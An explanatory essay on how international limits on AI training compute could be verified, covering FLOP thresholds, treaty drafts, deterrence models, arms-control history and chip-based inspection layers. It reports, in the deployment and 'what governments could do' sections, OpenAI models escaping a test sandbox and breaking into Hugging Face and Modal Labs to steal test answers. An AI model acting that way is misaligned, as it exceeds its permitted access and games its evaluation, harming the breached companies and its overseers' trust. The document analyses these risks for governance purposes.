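# Verifying limits on AI training when only deployment is observable

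## What a limit on training would forbid and what outsiders can see

Verifying a limit on AI training means checking from outside a laboratory that it is not training a more powerful system than an agreement allows. Most rules about AI are easier to verify because they concern what people do with a finished system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, forbids social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior and then treating them worse for it in an unrelated matter. Someone with a bad score can complain, a journalist can try out the product, and a regulator can ask the vendor who its customers are.

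*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. A company could break that rule without selling or announcing anything, and the trained model would be a file on its own disks. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) object in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that AI governance so far overwhelmingly targets use and deployment and leaves the infrastructure behind dangerous training runs largely unregulated. Part of the reason is probably that use is easier to check.

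The question became practical on July 28, 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it at the start of August. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

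The statement's signatories complain that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. This implies a need for verification, though the statement doesn't use the word. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that can confirm a slowdown is happening. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were still exploring how far the United States and China could cooperate on such checks.

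### How a model comes to exist, and who sees it

A current AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the numbers. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token, or word fragment, in enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. Post-training adjusts the same parameters further to make the model useful for tasks such as following instructions or writing working code. Much post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the developer's software adjusts the parameters to favor whatever led to success.

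Inference, which is running the model to get outputs, doesn't change the model's parameters. The law would use this difference to separate it from training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters, whether in pretraining, later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Writing a better prompt changes no parameters, so it would remain legal.

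Deployment means putting the model into use. External deployment, through an app or a paid interface, is visible to anyone with an account. In internal deployment, only the company's own staff and software use the model, and outsiders usually see nothing.

According to Nolan, for example, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. One had recently been released. OpenAI described the other, which was more capable, as an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. Outsiders seem to have learned of this model through the attack. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), wanted any effort to pace AI development to start with more domestic transparency about frontier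 training and internal deployment.

Watching a company's products also reveals little about where its computing power goes. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job on their chips under categories such as research and development, internal inference and external inference. In their hypothetical examples, research on new capabilities takes 66% of the total at a company that is not slowing down and 20% at one that is pacing itself. A customer would have no way to tell which share a company was using.

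### Counting the work in a training run

Compute is the computing power used for training or inference. It is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A training run uses a total number of FLOP, while chip makers quote a chip's speed in FLOP per second, which many authors confusingly write as FLOPS. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard reference chip, peaks at 990 trillion (about 10^15) FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format, according to the *Tentative Draft*.

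For language models there is a rule of thumb for the total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from counting. For each token the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP, and working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards costs about 4 more. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and then N counts only those.)

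Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, about the dimensions of the larger Llama 3 model that Meta released in April 2024:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If the developer has 10,000 H100s, the cluster won't reach its peak speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Assuming it reaches 40% of peak, the chips together deliver 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, and the run takes just under 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days. With a tenth of the chips, it would take six months.

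The developer can calculate C because it knows N and D. An outsider might at best know the number of chips and the number of days, which give only an upper bound on C. At full speed for 18 days, 10,000 H100s could have done 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times what they actually did. If the legal limit were 10^25 FLOP, an outsider who had counted every chip and day correctly still could not tell whether this developer had broken it.

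### Where the proposals draw the line

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds four that specify a compute threshold. Its appendix lists all four thresholds as outright bans. The two proposals not yet mentioned are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The last column below assumes the same 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak.

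| Proposal | Training banned above | Lighter rules above | Time to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (license) | 8 years |

The highest proposed threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues' agreement would forbid training the 70-billion-parameter model above. The other three proposals would allow it, and Miotti's and Aguirre's would not even require a license.

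Scher and colleagues set their limit below the 2025 frontier. They point out that two near-frontier models of that year, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, slightly exceed it. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends the low limit by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would require. MIRI also estimates that a training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars. Many organizations could afford that, and a verifier would have to monitor all of them. At the same prices, a run of 10^27 FLOP would cost about a billion dollars, so a verifier would have only a few organizations to monitor.

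The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is the least certain. Their paper mentions 10^25 FLOP only as an example of a figure from regulatory proposals, an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny, which is much milder than a ban. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the group may well have intended the stricter reading. Existing laws use similar thresholds to give developers extra duties, but still allow them to train above those thresholds. As a reader of MIRI's explanation pointed out, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53.

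A limit on training also needs rules for what counts toward it. Developers often make a small model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a larger one. Aguirre would count the larger model's training toward the small model's total, and the original training toward the total for any later fine-tuning. Trial models that people looked at and threw away would not count. Scher and colleagues instead set a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which also covers further training of existing models. Under either approach, a verifier has to know which earlier models were used to make a model, as well as the size of its last training run.

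Although the worry is about what a model can do, MIRI favors limiting the compute used to train it. Developers learn a model's abilities only after training, when it may be too late to contain the model, whereas an agreement can set a compute limit beforehand. But any fixed limit becomes outdated, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

### Declared and undeclared chips

The prover is the party that must show it is keeping the rules, and the verifier is the party that checks. In a treaty between two powers, each would be both prover and verifier. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says verification serves to catch violations, deter them, and let honest parties demonstrate that they comply. The board notes that many properties of frontier models are hard to verify even for their developers, but thinks it is possible now, or will be soon,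 to verify how much compute a developer has and how it divides that compute between training and inference.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The first is to show that declared computing follows the rules, which means that the models were produced the way the prover claims and have the properties the agreement requires, such as an acceptable result on a safety test. The second is to show that no undeclared computing breaks the rules. The verifier must account for the computing time of every known data center and make sure nobody has a hidden one, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same work. The paper classifies computing by its use, so a secret run in a known data center belongs to the second task.

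An honest prover can help inspectors verify its declared chips by handing over records, repeating part of a computation in front of them, or letting them install a meter. These measures do little to rule out hidden chips, because a state that has none has nothing to show inspectors. The verifier has to search, and the threshold sets the size of the smallest cluster it must find. Scher and colleagues would require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to operate in a monitored facility. According to MIRI, 16 H100s running at their full rated speed would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At 40% of that speed, they would need five years. MIRI concedes that clusters this small probably escape reliable monitoring.

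### When cheating does not pay

Any check can raise a false alarm against a prover who has kept the rules, or miss a violation. Making a test more sensitive usually reduces missed violations but increases false alarms. If a verifier examines 1,000 declared jobs a year with a test that wrongly flags 1% of them, it will wrongly accuse a compliant country about ten times a year.

Missed violations matter too, but verification does not have to catch every cheat. It has to make cheating a bad bet. Let p be the chance that the verifier detects a violation, L what the cheater loses if caught, and G what the cheater gains. Cheating does not pay if

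p × L > G

If the penalty for getting caught is four times the gain from cheating, any detection probability above 25% is enough to deter it. The relevant probability is the cheater's own estimate of the chance that other states will detect the violation and act on it. Refusing an inspection may not help the cheater avoid the penalty. Baker and colleagues observe that in nuclear non-proliferation, a party's refusal to cooperate can itself count as a sign of violation.

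False alarms make the condition harder to meet. If honest parties are also punished with probability f, they expect to lose f × L even when they comply, so the requirement becomes (p − f) × L > G. In the example, a 5% rate of false accusation raises the necessary detection rate from 25% to 30%.

The gain, G, is the hardest term to estimate. If a government believed that one secret training run would bring it a decisive military advantage, G could exceed any loss that other states were able to impose. Even certain detection would not deter that government if the only consequence were punishment afterward. The verifier would have to find the run early enough for someone to stop it, which means within 18 days for the model in the example trained on 10,000 chips.

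## The case that limits on development cannot be verified

A training run on 10,000 chips can finish in 18 days. Skeptics doubt that a verifier could find a forbidden run in that time without access that no government would grant to a rival. In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied which weapons technologies states have managed to limit, and they expected states to fail to limit AI. They argue that "the tension between detection and disclosure will doom the prospects for cooperation", where detection means catching violations and disclosure means everything else that inspectors learn while they look.

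### A product that nobody has to show

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without any inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this was possible because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long from "one source or another", which would have left the other powers time to respond.

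A large data center is also hard to hide, but a forbidden training run inside it need not change the building, and the finished model is a file. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, including some that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. The public learned of the model because Anthropic announced it, but a secret government program with the same ability would have strong reasons not to disclose it.

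So a verifier who watched only products would miss the violation. The skeptics are right only if satellites, power records and informants would also fail to reveal it, and the Mythos case provides no evidence about whether they would.

### The same chips for permitted and forbidden work

Vaynman and Volpe call a technology distinguishable if outsiders can easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. They judge this by four attributes: what the equipment looks like, whether both uses share a development path, whether their deployment patterns differ, and how fast one use can be converted into the other.

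Limits on AI training are hard to verify because the chips used to train a forbidden model are identical to the ones used to answer customers' questions. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a run that will continue to 10^25 FLOP looks the same as one that will stop just short of the limit, until the larger run exceeds it. Companies can do both training and inference in the same data centers, and switching a cluster from inference to training mostly requires loading different software.

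Interwar governments had this problem with aircraft. Factories that made commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers, and the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. Coe and Vaynman note that for land forces, governments could have banned the manufacture of all mechanized vehicles, including civilian ones. Inspectors would no longer have had to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones, but the ban would also have deprived the civilian economy of trucks.

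A cap on training compute resembles that second option but restricts less. It applies to everyone's large training runs, whatever their purpose, but not to inference or smaller models. Vaynman and Volpe were writing about military AI systems, whose purpose they expected to be hidden in source code. A compute cap makes verification easier because the verifier can ignore purpose, but the verifier still has to distinguish training from inference and count the FLOP correctly.

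### When a small breach is enough

A verifier must watch more closely when a cheater could gain more. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on a limit of zero changes the balance of power more. Skeptics fear that a ban on very capable AI is like the limit of zero, because one secret model might find thousands of flaws in a rival's software or help to build an even better model.

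Coe and Vaynman put this into a formula. In each period, a state can pay a cost k to try to arm in secret, and it succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth g more to it than being caught and punished. S is the value of the deal, which the state forfeits if the other side finds out, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Success always comes to light in their model, because the state wants to bargain with its new power. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, the state keeps its word if

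[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × g − k

This is a more detailed version of the earlier condition p × L > G, where the bracketed term is p, S is L, and the right-hand side is G.

Suppose λ is 20%, k is 1 and S is 10. If g is 30, monitors must catch at least 37.5% of attempts. If g is 45, they must catch at least 75%, so increasing the prize by half doubles the required detection rate. Cheating may be harder to detect with AI than the model assumes, since a state could train a system and keep using it in secret. If success no longer revealed the cheater, and monitors had the same chance τ of noticing any attempt, the required rates would rise to 50% and 80%.

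Yet a large prize cannot by itself make a deal impossible. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections reveal nothing except compliance, some level of imperfect monitoring will always support a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With good enough monitoring, the other side learns of a violation almost at once and is no worse off than if it had never signed, and until then both sides save the cost of a race. The proof assumes that enough access would make detection certain, which is more plausible for a missile factory than for chips in a building inspectors don't know about.

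### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to enough monitoring because inspectors also see things the treaty doesn't cover. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, which sets a minimum for τ. But it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather attack or outbuild its partner than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If deterrence requires a 75% detection rate and inspections become dangerous above 60%, no deal is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

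Their starkest case is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people on earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

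But the trade-off can change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere, at any time, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections itself. In the second round of talks, American negotiators asked for access to a single production plant and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing details of the permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

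Vaynman and Volpe also consider how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. They call this integration and use it to gauge how much inspectors are likely to see. They sorted 24 technologies by integration and distinguishability, some of them more than once as the technology changed.

| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to a deal | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections |
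| **Many uses** | Warships, aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: almost no deals |

The bottom right corner is called the "dead zone". Nuclear technology falls outside it because inspecting a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but satellites fall inside it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much about American space systems.

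AI seems to belong in the same category. A data center may hold a developer's research code and the weights of its best model, along with customers' data and perhaps military work. Supporters of a slowdown have proposed inspections that would give inspectors access to most of this. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work beside laboratory and data center staff, with physical access to hardware and research projects, and be able to question employees about their work. Similar worries about secrets troubled the talks on biological weapons inspections, which collapsed in 2001.

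Coe and Vaynman's theory gives a less definite forecast for AI. They expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms with no security role own the sites and the press already reports freely on the country. Many American data centers are commercial, though some of their owners also serve the armed forces. China is a more closed society, so their theory implies that the same inspection would be riskier for it. The dead zone is a historical pattern drawn from only a few technologies. Vaynman and Volpe say that technology doesn't determine whether states cooperate, which is hard to reconcile with their use of the word "doom".

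### Critics who object to something else

Several prominent critics of slowing AI down make no claim about verification. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. The Chinese experts in the article dismissed the American debate as an argument over how to contain China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the terms are the obstacle, because China will refuse a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should therefore be ready to use threats to get a mutual one.

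The policy writer Dean Ball comes closer in questions that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026). He asks who would decide whether the conditions for ending a pause had been met, and what would happen if the two governments disagreed. He also asks whether the United States would need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories and laboratories in third countries. If so, the verifier's job would extend well beyond the two signatories.

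All of these objections could be right even if verification worked perfectly, but competition does raise the standard that verification has to meet. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) supports a pact but argues that it makes no sense for either country to hold back unless it can be reasonably sure its rival is held back too.

### What governments could do instead

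Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology falls in the dead zone, states should manage behavior rather than capabilities. For AI, this would mean rules about how people and governments use their systems, such as a ban on certain cyberattacks. Other states can observe an attack without inspecting anyone's laboratory. However, Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states can respond only after the damage is done.

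Rules that apply when a company releases a model come too late to prevent harm that happens or starts inside the company. OpenAI models, one of them never meant for release, broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Axios reported that they also hacked at least one other company, Modal Labs. The incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. On a panel described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang said that hundreds of agents had worked together over an extended period. A law against hacking covers the break-ins, but requiring a license to sell the finished model would not have prevented them. Deployment rules also don't stop a government from stealing an unreleased model, or a company from using one internally to build its successor.

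Resilience means making society harder to damage, no matter who has a dangerous model. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defense against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection beyond aligning the models and stopping their spread. They don't argue that training limits are unverifiable, and they grant that slowing change can provide valuable time.

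Resilience protects against unreleased models when defenders know what to prepare for. Once a flaw is patched, no one can exploit it, including a secret AI project. But defenders learned what Mythos could do because Anthropic told them. If a rival had trained it in secret, the rival could have exploited flaws that the software's owners didn't know about.

Deterrence is the only one of the three that aims directly at development. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which a state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could start with covert action or cyberattacks and, in the extreme, extend to bombing data centers. Deterrence can work without a treaty, and it covers models that nobody releases.

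Deterrence through the threat of sabotage still depends on detection. A state cannot sabotage a project it hasn't noticed, so if training is as easy to hide as skeptics believe, deterrence and the treaty both fail. Deterrence also offers little protection against an accident in a project that rivals had chosen to tolerate. And a false alarm could lead to an attack, whereas under a treaty it might lead only to a diplomatic dispute.

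### The facts on which the case depends

The skeptics are right only if foreign intelligence services would usually miss a forbidden training run until it was over. Knowing how small a cluster those services can reliably find, and how long they take to find it, would settle this.

How much that size matters depends on how much compute the smallest dangerous run needs. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 79 years to reach 10^27. Cheating on this scale would be too slow to matter if a decisive advantage takes 10^27 FLOP. The skeptics' fear of small breaches is justified if 10^25 is enough, or if better methods lower the requirement to that level.

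For known data centers, the case holds only if inspectors cannot tell training from inference without reading the code or the data. Engineers can test this by having one team disguise a training run on monitored chips while another tries to spot it.

Finally, the argument depends on data centers having no equivalent of the sensor at the missile plant. A device would disprove this only if it caught disguised training and the security services on both sides had tried and failed to extract secrets through it.

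## The case that AI chips make training limits verifiable

A trained model may be only a file, but producing it takes a great many specialized chips, so supporters of training limits want inspectors to watch the chips. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note that compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because it is physical. Inspectors can also measure compute, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as measures.

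Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so a verifier can start counting the chips at the factory. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that AI chip factories should be easier to regulate than the factories that make Xanax, a controlled tranquilizer, because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them.

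Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* dates the field of AI verification to a month before the release of GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers from companies, universities and think tanks called on experts in computer security, hardware and cryptography to make AI development verifiable. Researchers in the field disagree about what an agreement should require of the owners of AI chips. Some would let companies keep training within limits and have inspectors check each run. Others would ban large training runs, so that inspectors mainly have to confirm that the chips are running existing models.

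### Letting companies train and checking each run

Harack and colleagues agree with the skeptics that states can't verify rules about data center computing today, but conclude that states could do so after five years of serious effort. They argue that a state can learn on its own roughly how much a rival is investing in chips and power, but can't reliably learn what the chips are computing unless the rival cooperates.

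One of their schemes would require data centers to install new devices built only for verification, and the two sides to set up a separate data center whose equipment both had checked. Computers there would analyze confidential records without exposing them, so a verifier might learn that a training run had stayed under the limit without seeing the code. This could do for AI what the sensor at the missile plant did for the INF Treaty. Harack and colleagues point out that cryptography already makes global verification possible on the internet, and they reject the common view that digital activity is harder to verify than physical activity.

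The five-year estimate in the July 2025 study rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that developers can spread a large run over several data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work. If any of these assumptions proves too pessimistic, verification should be easier than estimated. But the five years are a judgment about engineering work that had not yet been done. If that work had begun in earnest when the study came out, it would end in mid-2030.

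Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from existing research and 18 expert interviews. They propose six ways of gathering evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it could reveal a violation | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own activity | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
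| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
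| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. A complete version of any one could verify compliance by itself, and several together would make up for one another's weaknesses. Suppose each layer has a 30% chance of exposing a secret training run. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one succeeds is

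1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%

But half of the layers are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to evade the chip features, network taps and sensors until research progresses substantially. Whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work need less preparation, but the chance of detection with those three alone would be only 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. Monitors needed 75% in the earlier example with the larger prize. The three layers' failures may also be related, since a government that staffs a secret project with a small, loyal team weakens both the whistleblower program and the interviews.

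More layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer wrongly flags an honest country 1% of the time, and any alarm counts as an accusation, that country will face a false accusation about 6% of the time with six layers.

The framework covers only large projects, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips working for multiple months. At 40% of peak speed, 2,000 H100s would do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months. A verifier enforcing a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to catch runs a quarter as large as this one.

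Both studies conclude that engineers can solve the problem, which is encouraging. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two unconnected groups, because Miles Brundage worked on both. Both studies also mainly analyze designs, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or face serious attempts to break them.

### Banning large runs so that there is less to check

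To enforce a limit on training compute, inspectors must trace weights between runs as well as measure the compute each run uses. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and a company declares two training runs of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each. If the second run starts from the weights the first produced, the company has trained one model with 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and broken the rule. Under a rule that allows only inference, inspectors don't have to trace weights or add up compute, because any change to the weights is a violation.

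Scher and colleagues come close to such a rule in their draft treaty. They want to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely, which they think may take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by the two countries alone might gain a couple of years. They therefore want every other country to join, and would offer members security and access to AI infrastructure and impose sanctions on countries that refuse.

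The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. People could keep using current AI systems. To enforce the limits, intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips through supply chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward.

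Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to move them to monitored sites, where inspectors would first determine whether the chips were doing inference or training. Initially, the inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms will later reduce the number of inspections and let owners use the chips for more purposes.

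The draft allows some training runs, which inspectors would still have to measure, so it is not purely an inference-only rule. It also leaves small clusters unmonitored. At 40% of peak speed, a legal cluster of 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, which is enough for a run that requires approval. This gap matters little as long as a dangerous model needs far more compute.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Researchers can think of better algorithms without a data center, so chips help much less with verifying this ban, and the treaty would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and other evidence from people. This part of the agreement is closer to what the skeptics have in mind when they doubt that anyone can verify development.

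Scher and colleagues say the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today. That seems to contradict Harack and colleagues, whose many contributors include Aaron Scher, though contributors did not have to agree with every claim. The two papers probably differ because Harack and colleagues looked for checks that would protect even military secrets, while Scher and colleagues count leaks of sensitive information among the risks worth taking. Much of the five-year wait may therefore be needed to develop inspections that states can tolerate.

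A government that won't take that risk could take the cruder option of switching the chips off. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who describes himself as a non-expert, expects that a training pause today would probably mean shutting data centers down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can confirm that a building is drawing almost no power without learning any of its secrets, but its customers lose every service it provided. Verification tools would let the data centers turn back on. David thinks the tools are valuable mainly because they reduce what countries give up under a treaty, which makes a treaty more likely.

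### Inference first, training later

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, combines the two approaches in sequence. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call its course of action, Plan A, a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

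According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its compute. The whole world then pauses new training runs, probably by restricting the chips to inference and having inspectors check this. After long negotiations, training resumes under Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The plan advises against publishing the weights.

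Transparency would ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe between detecting violations and exposing secrets, because inspectors can't steal an algorithm that its owner has already published. Transparency would also take away much of what companies compete for, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect strong opposition from the leading companies.

They want training to resume because they doubt that a complete pause can last. The START treaties on nuclear weapons broke down after thirty years, and the longer a pause continues, the more time a secret project has to succeed. They call the lasting pause Plan S and think even a well-run version would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives Scher and colleagues' treaty as an example. Lifland, who also worked on Plan A, wants to pause AI research and development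 as soon as possible and then negotiate either Plan A or Plan S.

It isn't clear that Plan A would last longer. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's creators give the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If that estimate is right, the stronger argument for Plan A is that the world would use those years to train better models under supervision and learn how to make them safe. That argument depends on the supervision working. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that Plan S is the better choice if the deal is stable and more capable models would, early in the deal, add more danger than they removed.

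### How much to stake on inference checks

By late 2026, more people who work on verification wanted to prioritize inference, perhaps encouraged by recent technical progress. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes advances in cryptographic proofs that a company could use to show that a particular model produced a particular response. Such proofs could help inspectors confirm that chips are running permitted models, but the inspectors would still have to account for everything else the chips did.

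In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (December 1, 2026), Lui warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. She thinks inference checks have some use, and she does not want everyone to rush into training verification instead. She concedes that verifying training is arguably more demanding, but it would allow some training to continue.

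There are at least two good reasons for her caution. One is that a company can do much of the work for its next model while running only inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes, as a stopgap within the United States, that companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. The two main pitfalls it lists are that companies could generate training data in advance and that their engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

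Reinforcement learning illustrates the first pitfall, because producing the model's attempts at a task is inference. For each parameter and token, inference takes about 2 FLOP and training about 6. If the developer generates ten attempts for every one it trains on, it uses 20 FLOP on inference for every 6 on training. More than three-quarters of the arithmetic would be legal during the pause, and the developer could do the rest when the pause ended, or sooner on hidden chips. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on data from customers' use of their models. Auditors with the access of a privileged employee would check that the declared inference served customers. Such audits are much easier to arrange within one country than between rival countries.

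The other reason is that inference checks alone give states no safe way to end a pause. If governments want to resume training before training checks are ready, they can only extend the pause or let training restart without verification. This is less of a problem for Scher and colleagues than for Kokotajlo and colleagues, because Scher's group expects to need a very long halt and would allow only small training runs during it.

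People who would verify inference first answer that training is harder to check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring system that would record traffic inside data centers and examine random samples. In an online discussion of the paper, one participant called the two kinds of verification "different beasts" and suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. The work on inference would still be useful later, since the same recording equipment could help verify other rules. But an audit comes after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous model.

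A trial could settle much of the dispute. One team would try to hide training among declared inference on a monitored cluster, and another would try to make a permitted training run on the same cluster larger than declared, say twice as large. If inspectors caught both kinds of cheating about equally often, a ban on training would be little easier to verify than a limit on its size. If they caught the hidden training but missed the oversized run, states would have good reason to start by allowing only inference.

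### What could defeat both approaches

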